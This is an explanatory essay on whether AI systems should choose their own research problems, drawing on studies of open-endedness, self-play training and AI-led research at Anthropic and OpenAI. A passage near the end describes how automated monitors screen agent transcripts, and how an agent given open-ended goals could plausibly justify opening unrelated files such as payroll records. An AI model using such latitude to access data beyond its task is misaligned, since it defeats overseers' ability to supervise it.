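Open-ended search keeps producing new problems and solutions without a fixed final target. In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system's output and tries to predict what comes next. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable.

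Suppose an AI system produces a series of battery designs, and an engineer who has seen the first ten tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be her expected error when she predicts design T after seeing the first t designs.

- The output is novel if later designs keep getting harder to predict from the same starting point. For example, ℓ(10, 20) might be 3 and ℓ(10, 50) might be 5.
- It is learnable if seeing more designs improves her predictions. After she has seen 40 designs, for example, her error on design 50 might fall from 5 to 2.

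Random static on a television isn't open-ended by this definition, because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict the rest. A system that repeats one design isn't open-ended either, because it soon stops surprising the observer. The definition also makes open-endedness depend on who is observing, since designs a student can learn from may be obvious to an expert and incomprehensible to a child.

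Novel and learnable output can still be worthless. An endless series of increasingly elaborate card games might meet both criteria without helping anyone solve a practical problem, such as how to make a battery. Whoever chooses the observer and decides which errors count largely determines what the system will explore.

In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune tried to automate part of this choice. They had a language model judge which tasks people would find interesting, and used its answers to choose training tasks for another AI system. That system learned more than one trained on tasks chosen only by how quickly it was improving at them. The language model had learned what people find interesting from human writing, so people still supplied the standard indirectly.

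### A model that writes its own exercises

Absolute Zero, a training method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, has one language model both set and solve programming exercises. One cycle works roughly like this:

1. The model sees some earlier exercises and writes a new one, which consists of a short program and an input. The program might remove duplicates from a list and add up the remaining numbers, and the input might be 3, 3, 5.
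2. Other software runs the program and records the output, here 8. It rejects programs that crash or give different answers when it runs them again.
3. The model tries to solve the exercise with one part hidden. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives the output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. The software checks each answer by running code. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
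5. The model also earns a reward for setting the exercise, equal to one minus the share of attempts that succeeded. If two attempts in eight succeed, this reward is 0.75. If none succeed, it is zero.
6. Training uses both rewards to adjust the model, and the cycle starts again.

The rule in step 5 favours exercises that the model can solve only occasionally, so the exercises should get harder as it improves. Zhao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a lot of human text and code. Its average score on mathematics tests rose from about 24% to 39%, although it had practised only on programs. Its coding average rose from about 57% to 62%. Overall, it did slightly better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

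The model chose every exercise, but people chose the kinds of exercise, the programming language used to determine what was correct, and the rule that rewarded difficulty regardless of importance. Under that rule, a program that reverses a list, doubles every third number and subtracts 17 could earn a reward of 0.75 even if nobody will ever need it. This matters little in training, where the purpose is practice, but it would matter a lot if a company spent its laboratory budget on problems chosen in the same way.

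### Do AI's research ideas work?

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues compared human research ideas with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing, of whom 49 wrote new ideas and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing their origin. Reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones, at 5.6 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale, though perhaps slightly less feasible. Of 4,000 ideas that the system generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

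The novelty of an untested idea turned out to be a poor guide to its results. In a 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing whose ideas they were. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure, including novelty and excitement. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

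Forty-three projects are too few to rank the two groups with confidence. The ideas all came from one narrow area of AI research, and the model is now several generations old. But the follow-up is a better test of taste than the original study, because a researcher with good taste picks ideas that still look good after someone has tried them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives newer evidence about smaller decisions. The company collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The best model from November 2025 had the better proposal 51% of the time, and the best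 from April 2026 did 64% of the time.

The comparison between people and AI is unfair, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the company deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly. The test is more useful for comparing models, since they all faced the same moments, but with only 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points. The judge was also a Claude model, which might prefer suggestions that resemble its own. And choosing the next step in an investigation is much easier than choosing what to investigate, because each step can be judged by whether it helps solve a problem that has already been chosen.

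### Who sets the direction inside AI companies?

People still set research priorities at OpenAI, even though AI companies use their own models for research more than almost anyone and are likely to be among the first to let AI choose the problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People at the company also judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

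OpenAI also sorted the text its coding agents produced by type of work, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share. That fits its account, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. One sentence about which experiment to run might lead an agent to write 50,000 words of code, whether a person or an agent wrote that sentence. The company's data on interventions are more informative, and show that someone stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. So people often kept directing the work after they had set the task.

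Anthropic described a similar division in June, when it wrote that "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method". In one project, its agents looked for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

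In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The headline figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. It is easy to read this as a claim that Claude sets the direction of a quarter of the research, but the word has a narrower meaning here. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the top three levels of the scale, which Epoch AI developed:

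| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Write the prompt and supervise |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Identifies the problem, works out what to do, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use | Nothing |

An agent can lead a task without choosing it. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, the level that includes choosing the problem. AL5 also requires several other steps, so the scale may be slow to show a change in who chooses the problems. If agents began to pick their own problems but people still approved every release, the work would presumably not count as AL5.

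Anthropic's own models also made the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and other work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. The two may well make the same mistakes, such as giving AI too much credit when a person made the key decision in an unrecorded conversation. Anthropic could check this by having outside researchers rate a random sample of the same tasks.

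The company has since let an outside organisation, METR, investigate its research for 11 weeks. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the speed-up came from using AI as a research assistant. It also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

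This is better evidence than the company's own index, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so because the details could help other developers move faster.

### What would self-chosen problems add?

Anthropic argues that AI research needs good taste less often than people think. Between big ideas, which come years apart, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Genewein and colleagues similarly attribute most gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms to many small improvements. If so, companies can make a lot of progress with agents that only work on problems people give them.

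Letting an AI choose its own problems would help more where people don't know what to ask. Suppose the battery company's agent is testing cheap coatings, and one poor sample recovers some of its lost capacity after a week's rest. An agent that selects only for low price will discard the sample, much as the maze algorithm discarded robots that turned back from a dead end. An agent that can spend 5% of its laboratory time investigating surprises might find out why the sample recovered, and the cause might be useful in a different battery. The company would still have set the overall purpose and the budget, so this kind of discovery doesn't require an AI with its own purposes.

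Letting an agent choose its own research problems would make it harder to supervise. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checks their actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. A reviewer can easily see that an agent assigned to repair a simulation has no reason to open payroll records, but an agent assigned to investigate whatever seems interesting can give a plausible reason for opening almost any file.

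A reward for novelty may also encourage an agent to go where nobody expected, as the maze robots could once the outer walls were gone. But those walls had made novelty search work by confining the robots to the maze. Limits on an agent's tools, data and subject can similarly make its search more productive as well as safer, if the answer lies within them.

People could also let agents propose problems but keep the final choice. Si and colleagues' work suggests they shouldn't choose from written proposals alone, because experts overrated the AI ideas before anyone had tried them. Suppose an agent proposes 100 projects, of which ten are worthwhile, and a full project costs $100,000. If managers pick ten from the written proposals and two are worthwhile, each success costs $500,000. If they first run a $2,000 trial of each project, and the results help them pick ten that include six worthwhile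 ones, each success costs $200,000, including the trials.

Trials that take few resources would help most with problems that show early signs of success. They would help little with a project like the vacuum tube, whose value for computing appeared only decades later. For such projects, both people and AI systems would have to judge what is interesting before they have much evidence that it is useful.
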